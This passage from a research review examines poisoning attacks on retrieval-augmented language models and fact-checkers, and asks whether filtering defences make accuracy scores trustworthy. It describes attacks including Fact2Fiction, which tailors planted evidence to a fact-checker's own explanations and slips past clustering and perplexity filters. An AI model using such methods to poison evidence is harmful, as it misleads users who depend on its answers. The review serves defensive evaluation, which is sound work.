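| STEEL, altered documents | 53.9% | 32.9% | 17.1% | 6.3% |
| Direct, planted instruction | 50.2% | 40.9% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| STEEL, planted instruction | 53.9% | 52.5% | 53.3% | 42.8% |

Even without poison, the best result was just under 54%, so a perfect filter would still leave many wrong verdicts. STEEL resisted planted instructions well but not altered documents, so an operator who tested it only against planted instructions would overestimate its safety.

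Altering one document in three cut RAFTS's exact accuracy from 51.7% to 9.2%, and altering the other two made little further difference. Wang and colleagues also calculated a score that gives partial credit for nearby labels and deducts 25 points for each step away from the correct one on the scale from false to true. On that measure, RAFTS fell only from 82.5% to 61.4%, so its wrong verdicts still earned more than half credit on average. RAFTS builds arguments for both sides, so it may often have moved to "half true" when one document contradicted the other two, but the published scores don't show which labels it chose. An experimenter who counts only complete reversals would miss such a shift.

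GPE doesn't measure the effect of removing poisoned documents. Its poison replaces genuine evidence, so adding one poisoned document reduces the genuine ones from three to two. Oracle removal would leave only those two, and the published results don't include accuracy with two genuine documents alone. Other researchers could run this comparison, because the benchmark's tools can exclude poisoned items. They would also need to decide how to score a judge that answers "uncertain" when all its evidence is poisoned. The correct label doesn't change with the evidence, so GPE marks this answer as wrong for most claims, although it is a sensible response to documents that the judge has reason to doubt.

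### One misleading document on a health question

*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) shows more clearly what happens when a judge has one document or none. It used health questions, such as whether a particular drug can treat eczema, and documents from two collections made for TREC, a long-running series of tests for search systems. Experts had marked the original documents as helpful or harmful, and language models wrote more misleading ones. Another language model checked whether each response took the correct side.

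These are GPT-4.1's results on 27 questions about general health and 22 about COVID-19, with the question worded neutrally:

| Document supplied | General health | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 86.3% |
| Helpful | 98.2% | 95.3% |
| Harmful, written by people | 37.7% | 70.3% |
| Misleading, written from scratch by a model | 4.4% | 19.2% |

Deleting a misleading document should help a lot when it is the only one retrieved, because GPT-4.1 did far better with no document than with a misleading one. The benefit probably depends on what the model already knows, so it would not extend to questions about a drug that regulators withdrew last week.

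Losing the helpful document lowers accuracy on general health questions by only about 9 points, but the drop is larger when the user starts from a false belief. The researchers wrote prompts in which the user either said a doctor had recommended an ineffective treatment and asked how it works, or expressed disbelief in an effective one. With these prompts, GPT-4.1 answered 66.7% of general health questions correctly without a document and 93.0% with a helpful one. Removing the helpful document would therefore lower accuracy by about 26 points for these users.

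When Amirshahi and colleagues supplied a helpful and a misleading document together, the order of the two made little difference. They conclude that helpful evidence in the pool can preserve accuracy even when misleading documents are present. A filter that removes the helpful document and misses the misleading one would leave the model in one of the conditions in the bottom two rows of the table.

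The no-document results are uncertain because they come from few questions. For general health, the 95% interval around 88.9% runs from about 74% to 100%. The correct answer to each question is also either that a treatment works or that it doesn't, so the results do not show when a model should have found the evidence insufficient.

### Fact2Fiction and what a filter does to verdicts

He, Li and colleagues (2025) tested removal directly in *FACT2FICTION*. They attacked two fact-checkers, DEFAME and InFact, which use language models to split a claim into smaller questions and search for evidence on each. Splitting the claim makes the PoisonedRAG attack less effective, because a passage written about the whole claim may not match the smaller searches.

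Like the fact-checker it attacks, Fact2Fiction breaks the claim into smaller questions, up to ten of them. It plans a false answer to each question and writes evidence to support it. It puts a likely search query in front of each piece of evidence so that the fact-checker will retrieve it. The attacker needs no access to the fact-checker's internals, but submits the claim beforehand and reads the explanation that comes with the verdict. The attack then concentrates its evidence on the points that the explanation relied on most.

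For example, a fact-checker rejected the claim that a new food bill in New Zealand bans gardening, explaining that people could still grow food for themselves and trade it. Fact2Fiction attacked that reason by planning evidence that strict registration rules for sharing and trading food would severely limit home gardeners, rather than just repeating that the bill restricts gardening.

The experiments used AVeriTeC, a set of real claims with web evidence collected for each. The researchers kept only the claims that each system had correctly supported or refuted before the attack, 269 for DEFAME and 274 for InFact. They then added poisoned texts equal to 1% of the clean evidence, or about eight per claim on average. The filter applied TrustRAG's clustering step to the passages from each search.

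He and colleagues report the share of verdicts that the attack reversed and the share that were wrong in any way. Subtracting one from the other gives the verdicts that became "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence". Each cell shows the figure without the filter, then with it:

| Fact-checker and attack | Reversed | Wrong but not reversed | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEFAME, PoisonedRAG | 33.5% → 10.0% | 14.1% → 25.3% | 52.4% → 64.7% |
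| DEFAME, Fact2Fiction | 42.4% → 26.0% | 13.4% → 21.2% | 44.2% → 52.8% |
| InFact, PoisonedRAG | 35.8% → 13.9% | 17.8% → 15.7% | 46.4% → 70.4% |
| InFact, Fact2Fiction | 46.0% → 26.6% | 19.3% → 20.9% | 34.7% → 52.5% |

In the top row, the filter prevents 70% of the reversals but reduces the share of wrong verdicts of any kind by only 26%, from 47.6% to 35.3%. Reversals drop by 23.5 points and correct verdicts rise by 12.3, so nearly half of the improvement in the attack success rate is offset by an increase in less severe errors. On InFact, almost all of the improvement becomes correct verdicts.

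The amount of evidence left after filtering may explain the difference. Without the filter, 65.6% of what DEFAME retrieved under PoisonedRAG was poisoned, so each search for five passages returned about 1.7 clean ones. With the filter, the poisoned share was 13.4%. Even if the filter removed no clean passages, DEFAME would have had only about two passages left per search. The same calculation gives InFact about four, because far less of what it retrieved was poisoned before filtering. A fact-checker with two passages has more reason to return "not enough evidence". This explanation is likely but not certain, since the two systems also differ in how they search and reach a verdict.

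More of Fact2Fiction's poisoned passages passed the filter than PoisonedRAG's. On DEFAME, 46.2% of the evidence was still poisoned after filtering. Fact2Fiction's passages answer different questions, so they are less likely to form one dense group. A perplexity filter would also work poorly, because the perplexity scores of poisoned and clean evidence overlapped heavily.

Some of the remaining errors may have nothing to do with the attack or the filter. The systems ran at a setting that makes their output vary between runs, and the researchers selected claims that each system had judged correctly once. The systems would probably get some of these wrong on a second run, even without poison. The main defence tests cover only attacked claims, so they can't show how many correct verdicts the filter would change when there is no attack. The selection also leaves out every claim whose correct label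 is "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence", which are the claims where a filter would cause errors if it turned real disagreement into false agreement.

### Contaminated evidence and GLAD

Some fact-checkers use a small model trained to classify claims from retrieved sentences. Poisoned sentences can harm such a model during training. In *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026) had a language model write five misleading sentences for every training claim in RAWFC, which has three labels (true, false and half), and LIAR-RAW, which has six. The sentences were meant to push true claims towards false, false claims towards true and mixed claims towards either extreme.

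GLAD, a proposed filter, retrieves twenty sentences and keeps the ten least suspicious. Half of a sentence's suspicion score measures how much its embedding differs from those of the other retrieved sentences. For the other half, GLAD sorts the sentences into three groups by vocabulary and penalises those that are far from the largest group or belong to a small one. GLAD therefore penalises sentences that differ from the rest, while TrustRAG and RAGDefender look for sentences that are too similar to each other.

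These are the classifier's F1 scores, which combine how often a label is right with how many of the claims with that label the classifier finds. The scores are averages over five training runs, with the share of poison removed in brackets:

| Dataset and retriever | Clean | Poisoned | TrustRAG | RAGDefender | GLAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAWFC, nomic | 0.556 | 0.519 | 0.545 (68%) | 0.507 (27%) | 0.570 (85%) |
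| RAWFC, qwen | 0.574 | 0.533 | 0.563 (72%) | 0.533 (29%) | 0.563 (86%) |
| LIAR-RAW, nomic | 0.271 | 0.140 | 0.201 (55%) | 0.151 (35%) | 0.236 (72%) |
| LIAR-RAW, qwen | 0.266 | 0.133 | 0.226 (54%) | 0.137 (38%) | 0.239 (70%) |

Poison halved the score on LIAR-RAW, and GLAD recovers most of that loss. In the top row, the poisoned classifier scores slightly lower with RAGDefender than with no defense, but RAGDefender's results varied so much between runs that this could be chance.

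The filters reduced twenty sentences to ten, and removing ten at random would catch half of the poison on average. GLAD detected 70% to 86% of the poison, which is clearly better than random removal, but RAGDefender detected 27% to 38%, which is worse. The comparison may be unfair to the older filters, because Qazi and colleagues describe a TrustRAG that removes the smaller group and a RAGDefender that removes the most isolated sentences, which does not match the original designs.

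Because GLAD always discards ten of the twenty retrieved sentences, it must remove many clean ones. If five of the twenty were poisoned and it caught 70% of them, it would also discard six or seven of the fifteen clean sentences. On corpora with no poison, every sentence it removed was clean, yet the F1 score changed by at most 0.012, which is within the normal variation between runs. The ten remaining sentences seem to have given this classifier enough evidence.

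The researchers poisoned only the evidence for training claims and left the evidence for test claims clean. The scores therefore measure how well each filter protects training, but not what happens when a fact-checker in use retrieves poison for a new claim. The poison was also written without knowledge of GLAD. Qazi and colleagues point out that an attacker who knew the filter could use the same vocabulary as the genuine sentences.

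The reported F1 covers all the labels together, so the effect on each verdict is unknown. A separate score for the "half" claims in RAWFC would be useful, because genuine evidence for such a claim often points both ways. A sentence that supports the less common view may stand out from the rest just as a poisoned one does. GLAD could then remove it and push the classifier towards "true" or "false", which was also the attacker's goal for these claims.

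## Whether removed poison makes downstream scores reliable

Developers of removal filters usually report that the filter removed most of the poisoned passages and that the attack success rate (ASR) fell. It is tempting to conclude that the system's accuracy, or its place in a ranking, is now as trustworthy as it would have been without an attack. That conclusion needs five premises:

- The poison is gone from the context.
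- The passages that remain are enough to answer the question.
- Removal affects all questions, and all the systems under comparison, about equally.
- The answer grader marks outputs correctly.
- The scoring rule treats abstentions sensibly.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. A low attack success rate (ASR) is evidence only about whether the poison is gone, and that evidence is indirect.

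### What a low attack success rate leaves open

A filter can lower the ASR by removing the poison, or by removing so much text that the reader declines to answer. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks in which a single planted passage presents the false answer as a recent correction. Both count a refusal as a failed attack. This makes sense when the attacker wants one particular false answer, but it would give a perfect ASR of 0% to a filter that deleted every passage and left the reader replying "I don't know".

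*CamoDocs* tested TrustRAG on NeoQA, a set of questions about invented news events that a model is unlikely to have seen in training. TrustRAG deletes a cluster of passages whose similarity exceeds a threshold, so a lower threshold deletes more. Under attack, lowering the threshold from 0.99 to 0.70 raised the share of retrieved passages deleted from 41% to 77% and cut the attack success rate from 25% to 9%. On the unpoisoned corpus, the same change cut accuracy from 12.6% to 4.9%, barely above the 3.3% that the model scored with no passages. An experimenter who looked only at the attack success rate would choose 0.70 and miss this loss of accuracy.

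The ASR also depends on which questions it covers. Suppose the retriever returns a poisoned passage for 90 of 100 targeted questions, the filter removes it for 80 of those, and the attack succeeds on 8 of the remaining 10. The ASR for the whole system is 8%, calculated over all 100 questions. It is 8.9% over the questions for which the retriever returned poison, and 80% over those for which poison reached the reader, which shows how vulnerable the reader is when the filter fails.

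The gap between two attacks can depend on whether the attack success rate (ASR) counts all questions or only those for which the retriever returned a planted passage. On MS-MARCO with Llama 3 8B as the reader, Lu and colleagues report an ASR of 62% for their own attack and 58% for a reworded version of CorruptRAG. The retriever returned a planted passage for 66% of questions under their attack and 83% under CorruptRAG. If every success needed such a passage, the attacks succeeded on 94% and 70% of the questions where one was retrieved, and the gap grows from 4 points to 24. These conditional rates are approximate because the retrieval counts include passages planted for other questions.

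Experimenters must also decide whether to include questions that the system got wrong before the attack. In Zhao and colleagues' main test on Natural Questions, the attack succeeded on 82 of 100 questions. The system had answered 66 correctly on the clean corpus, and the attack succeeded on 52 of those, or 78.8%. The other 30 successes replaced a wrong answer or a refusal with the attacker's answer. A filter that blocked all 82 attacks and restored the original contexts would therefore recover 52 correct answers and return the other 30 questions to a wrong answer or a refusal.

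### Whether the remaining passages are enough

Accuracy is a more direct test of the remaining context than the ASR, but it mixes what the passages contribute with what the model remembers. *CamoDocs* separates the two by including runs without retrieval. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B with TrustRAG at its default threshold:

| Condition | NeoQA: passages removed | NeoQA: correct | HotpotQA: passages removed | HotpotQA: correct |
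|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | all | 3.3% | all | 37.2% |
| Clean corpus, no filter | none | 29.1% | none | 49.1% |
| Clean corpus, TrustRAG | 91.5% | 5.8% | 12.8% | 43.7% |
| Poisoned corpus, TrustRAG | 55.2% | 9.1% | 25.5% | 33.8% |

On HotpotQA, the filter lowered clean accuracy by only 5.4 points, which sounds like a modest cost. But retrieval had added only 11.9 points to what the model could do from memory. The share of that benefit that survives filtering is

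(accuracy with filter − accuracy without retrieval) / (accuracy without filter − accuracy without retrieval).

For HotpotQA this is 6.5/11.9, or 55%, so the filter removed nearly half of the benefit of retrieval. For NeoQA the share is about 10%. TrustRAG also rewrites the passages and uses the model's memory, so removing passages may not have caused the whole loss.

The same calculation makes some reassuring results less convincing. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on Natural Questions, Llama scored only one point higher with retrieval than from memory, so a high accuracy score after filtering is almost no evidence that the remaining passages were good.

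On NeoQA, the system with TrustRAG answered more questions correctly when the corpus was poisoned (9.1%) than when it was clean (5.8%). A likely reason is that the attack used varied passages, so TrustRAG deleted less. The attackers also mixed genuine text about the question into each poisoned passage as camouflage, so some of the surviving poison may have helped the system answer. An operator could therefore have mistaken the higher score for a sign of a cleaner corpus.

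### Whether removal falls evenly

Filtering lowers scores without changing comparisons if every dataset and every system loses the same small share of correct answers. TrustRAG doesn't meet that condition across datasets, since it removes 12.8% of clean text on HotpotQA and 91.5% on NeoQA. A language model wrote NeoQA's 1,440 articles about a small number of fictional storylines, so passages on the same event probably resemble one another much more than Wikipedia passages do. A company's internal documents might have the same problem.

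Defences also protect some reading models more than others. *CamoDocs* tests its camouflage attack on GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 using HotpotQA. With a filter that only looks for copies of the question, which this attack avoids, the attack success rate was 75.5% for GPT-5.4-mini and 72.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5. With TrustRAG, the rates were 23.9% and 8.3%. The gap between the models was therefore about 16 points with TrustRAG, compared with about 3 with the simpler filter, probably because TrustRAG relies on each model's own knowledge.

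Whether GPT-5.4-mini or Claude Haiku 4.5 resists planted instructions better depends on the defence, so a claim that one is the more robust reader would need to name the defence. One of the filters uses Isolation Forest, a standard method for finding outliers, to drop the two most unusual of the five retrieved passages. With this filter, the attack succeeded on 62% of questions for GPT-5.4-mini and 18% for Haiku. With RobustRAG, which removes no passages, it succeeded on 25% for GPT-5.4-mini and 52% for Haiku.

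### Two systems and thirty empty contexts

A filter can reverse a ranking even if it removes all the poison. In an invented example, systems A and B are given the same 100 questions and use the same filter, which leaves no passages for 30 of them. A answers 80% of questions correctly when it has passages and 60% when it has to answer from memory. B answers 88% correctly with passages and abstains without them.

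| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 70 questions with passages | 56 | 61.6 |
| Correct on the 30 questions without passages | 18 | 0 |
| Score if abstentions count as wrong | 74% | 61.6% |
| Score if abstentions are excluded | 74% | 88% |

If both systems had full contexts on all 100 questions, B would lead 88% to 80%. After filtering, A leads by 12.4 points if abstentions count as wrong, but B leads by 14 points if the experimenter excludes them. The ASR is zero for both systems throughout, so it can't be used to detect the reversal.

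A can outscore B with fewer than 30 empty contexts. If the filter empties a share e of the contexts, A scores 80 − 20e and B scores 88 − 88e when abstentions count as wrong. The scores are equal at e = 8/68, so A leads once the filter empties more than about 12% of contexts. A's lead also depends on the kind of question. If the 30 questions were about last week's news and A got only 20% right from memory, A would score 62%, practically level with B.

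Neither way of treating abstentions is right for every purpose. Counting them as wrong rewards a system for guessing, while excluding them would give 100% to a system that answered one easy question and declined the rest. An experimenter can avoid the problem by reporting both that B answered 70% of the questions and that it got 88% of those right.

If a ranking requires a single number, the experimenter can give one point for a right answer, zero for an abstention and −w for a wrong answer. A has 74 right answers and 26 wrong ones, so it scores 74 − 26w. B has 61.6 right and 8.4 wrong, so it scores 61.6 − 8.4w and leads when w is above about 0.70. A w of zero might be reasonable for a quiz, but w should be well above one for questions about drug doses, where a wrong answer can do far more harm than a refusal. The filter's developer cannot choose w for the operator, and experimenters should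 fix it before they see the results.

### What the grader can get wrong

All these scores assume that the grader marks outputs correctly. Human checks of model graders often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects the rate of agreement for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if both graders had marked at random with the same frequencies. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

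Lu and colleagues had three researchers mark 100 outputs per dataset for attack success and compared the majority view with the marks from a DeepSeek model:

| Dataset | Both: success | Only the model: success | Only people: success | Both: failure | ASR by model and by people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 70 | 1 | 3 | 26 | 71%, 73% | 0.90 |
| HotpotQA | 73 | 5 | 2 | 20 | 78%, 75% | 0.81 |
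| MS-MARCO | 52 | 2 | 2 | 44 | 54%, 54% | 0.92 |

On Natural Questions, the model and the people agreed on 96 of 100 outputs. With success rates of 71% and 73%, they would agree about 60% of the time by chance (0.71 × 0.73 + 0.29 × 0.27). Kappa is therefore (0.96 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60), or 0.90.

This is a good result for the grader, but Lu and colleagues tested no defence, so most of the outputs came from successful attacks. With a working filter, most would come from failed ones. On HotpotQA, the grader labelled 5 of the 25 outputs that people marked as failures as successes, a false-alarm rate of 20%. If its error rates stayed the same and a filter cut the true ASR to 5%, the measured ASR would be about 24%, and kappa would fall from 0.81 to about 0.28. With the grader's error rates on Natural Questions, the measured ASR would be about 8%. The 20% comes from only 25 outputs, and failed attacks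 may be easier to recognise after filtering, so the real distortion could be much smaller. Experimenters can find out by checking the grader on outputs produced after filtering.

*CamoDocs* checks its automated grading against human grading. GPT-4.1-mini and three people marked the outputs for 100 HotpotQA questions under each of seven defences, all against the camouflage attack. When a language model screened the passages, the attack success rate was 72% according to GPT-4.1-mini and 70% according to the people. With TrustRAG, the figures were 29% and 26%. The averages over all seven defences were within one percentage point of each other.

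Totals can match even when individual judgments differ, because opposite errors cancel out. The grader and the people agreed on 91 of the 100 TrustRAG outputs. Together with the totals, this implies that the grader counted six successes that the people rejected, about a fifth of those it reported under TrustRAG, and missed three that they accepted. The grader gave the question-copy filter and Isolation Forest the same ASR, 75%, while the people gave them 76% and 72%. A four-point gap is small for 100 questions, but papers sometimes rank defences on gaps that size.

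Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, tested oracle removal with a much weaker grader. They planted misleading safety claims, for example that high-dose supplements carry no risk, and had a small language model rate each answer from 0 (safe) to 3 (severe). Their danger rate is the share of answers rated 2 or 3, so it measures harmful advice and not whether the attacker's chosen answer appeared. These are the results for a reader with 1.5 billion parameters answering single questions:

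| Share of documents poisoned | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger rate, no filter | 9.3% | 14.7% | 11.0% |
| Danger rate, oracle removal | 14.3% | 10.3% | 8.7% |

Even perfect removal showed no clear benefit, and at the lowest level of poisoning the danger rate was higher with removal than without it. One reason may be that the poison had done little damage. The danger rate did not rise steadily with the amount of poison, and in a related test it was already 7% with no poison.

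The grader is another possible reason. On 194 responses that people had also rated, it marked 41% as dangerous, while the people marked 15%. Its kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.12. The published error rates imply that it agreed with the people on about 61% of responses, compared with 56% expected by chance. Raw agreement can mislead when dangerous responses are rare. A grader that called every response safe would have agreed with the people on 85% of responses, but its kappa would be zero.

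Errors like these make real differences look smaller. If a grader flags a share s of dangerous answers and a share f of safe ones, the measured change in the danger rate is the true change multiplied by s − f. Yu and colleagues' figures imply that s is about 58% and f is 38%, so a true drop of 10 percentage points would be measured as about 2. The false-alarm rate must have been lower in the single-question test, where the grader flagged at most 15% of answers, but random variation could still hide a modest benefit.

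In another test from the same study, the reader held a four-turn conversation and kept the passages from earlier turns in its prompt. By the last turn, danger rates were much higher, and removing poison according to the true labels lowered them for all four models, for example from 67% to 56% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 39% to 28% for Llama 3 8B. The test used the same grader, so the size of these drops is uncertain, but their consistent direction suggests that removal helps when the poison has a real effect.

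A poor grader can also make an effect appear where there is none. When Yu and colleagues told Mistral-7B to identify and reconcile contradictions before answering, the share of answers the grader marked as dangerous rose from 18% to 57%. In a smaller sample marked by humans, the share was 6% without the instruction and 5% with it. The grader tended to mistake careful discussion of a risk for dangerous advice. A filter that changed how often the reader model discussed risks could produce a similar false result.

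### The case for trusting filtered scores

Defenders of removal filters can reply that nobody needs to prove the premises one at a time. If a filtered system under attack answers about as many questions correctly as the undefended system does on a clean corpus, then the filter, the remaining context and the reader must be working well enough together. Several papers report results like this. For example, with Edemacu and colleagues' trained filter and GPT-3.5 as the reader, accuracy under attack came within two points of clean accuracy on all three of their datasets.

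In *CamoDocs*, filtering out near-copies of the question kept ASR below 12% for all three earlier attacks on every dataset and all three open-weight readers, with little loss of clean accuracy.

Results like these are good evidence that a filter is worth using against the tested attacks. On HotpotQA, Edemacu and colleagues measured accuracy under attack at 4% without a filter and 90% with one. Ordinary grading error could not explain a difference that large, so an operator choosing between that filter and no filter has enough information to decide.

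The evidence is weaker for using the filtered score to make finer distinctions, such as ranking two readers whose scores are three points apart. The result also may not carry over to another attack, since the camouflage attack succeeded on 75% of HotpotQA questions despite the same question-copy filter.

Average accuracy can also stay the same when individual answers change. This happens if, after filtering, a system gets eight questions wrong that it used to get right and eight right that it used to get wrong. The changes may follow a pattern. For example, the system might get worse at questions about recent events, where it needed the removed passages, and better at old trivia, where the passages had been a distraction. A user who relies on it for news would then be worse off.

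### A test that separates the causes

An experimenter can test the premises by running the same questions under several conditions, with the same reader and prompt, and with a grader that does not know which condition produced an answer. The scores in this table are invented:

| Condition | Correct |
|---|---|
| Clean corpus, no filter | 80% |
| Clean corpus, filter | 76% |
| Poisoned corpus, no filter | 20% |
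| Poisoned corpus, filter | 60% |
| Poisoned corpus, oracle removal | 68% |
| Poisoned corpus, random removal of the same number | 25% |
| Poisoned corpus, filter and refilling | 72% |

Here the filtered system scores 20 points below its clean, unfiltered score. Oracle removal, which makes no mistakes, reaches 68%. That is still 12 points below the clean score, because the poison pushed genuine passages out of the candidate set. The filter's errors account for the other 8 points. Refilling the context recovers 12 points, which suggests that the reader mostly lacked evidence.

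Random removal drops as many passages per question as the filter did but chooses them at random. In this example it gains only 5 points over no filter, so the filter's much larger gain comes from choosing the right passages, not from shortening the prompt. The experimenter should also run random removal on the clean corpus. If the filter lowers the score there by 4 points and random removal lowers it by 1, the filter tends to remove useful evidence.

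A run without retrieval would show how much of each score the reader could achieve from memory. For defences that do more than remove passages, a run with only removal switched off would show how much the other parts contribute. *CamoDocs* comes close to this by testing a version of TrustRAG with a different clustering method. Against the camouflage attack on HotpotQA, that version found almost no clusters to delete, and the ASR was 37% to 39%. The ASR was 29% with the usual clustering and about 75% with the question-copy filter, which this attack evades. Most of TrustRAG's protection against this attack therefore seems to come from its use of the model's knowledge rather than from removing passages.

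Oracle removal should mean taking out every poisoned passage, including those written for other questions. Lu and colleagues planted one passage per question in a shared corpus with at most 127 clean passages for Natural Questions. Under their attack, poison filled 47% of the top five places, or more than two per question, so many of the poisoned passages had been written for other questions. Such a passage can mislead a reader without leading it to the answer that the ASR counts, so the experimenter should also sort outputs into correct answers, the attacker's answer, other wrong answers and abstentions.

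Small differences between conditions are easier to assess when the results are compared question by question. McNemar's test does this by counting only the questions on which two conditions give different results. Zhao and colleagues used it to compare two versions of their attack, which succeeded on 82 and 73 of the same 100 questions. Only the stronger version succeeded on 15 questions, and only the weaker one on 6. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time, so the nine-point gap could be chance. Lu and colleagues could not rely on such a comparison, because their separate runs may have drawn different questions. *CamoDocs* treats 100 questions as too few and uses 1,000 from each of its three main datasets.

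To rank two systems, the experimenter should run both under every condition and check whether the gap between them changes. If system B leads system A by eight points on the clean corpus but trails by twelve with the filter on, the filter has reversed the ranking, whatever the attack success rate.

Published studies already cover parts of this design:

| Study | Conditions with scored answers |
|---|---|
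| Zhou and colleagues | Clean and poisoned, each with and without the filter; no retrieval |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Clean and poisoned, each with and without the filter |
| Shen and colleagues | Clean and poisoned, each with and without the filter |
| Qazi and colleagues | Clean and poisoned, each with and without the filter, with poison only in the training evidence |
| Edemacu and colleagues | Clean without the filter; poisoned with and without it |
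| He and colleagues | Poisoned with and without the filter, on claims the system had first judged correctly |
| Jiao and colleagues | Clean with the filter; poisoned with and without it, using five and ten candidates |
| *CamoDocs* | Clean with and without filters; poisoned with filters; no retrieval |
| Yu and colleagues | Clean without a filter; poisoned with no filter, with three ordinary filters and with oracle removal |

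None of these rows includes random removal. Jiao and colleagues' larger candidate sets come closest to refilling. Only Yu and colleagues' row includes oracle removal, and its grader was too weak to detect a small benefit. Researchers could add the missing conditions to most of these experiments with fairly little extra work. They planted the poison themselves, so they already have the labels that oracle removal requires, and each extra condition needs only another run of the reader and grader on the same questions.
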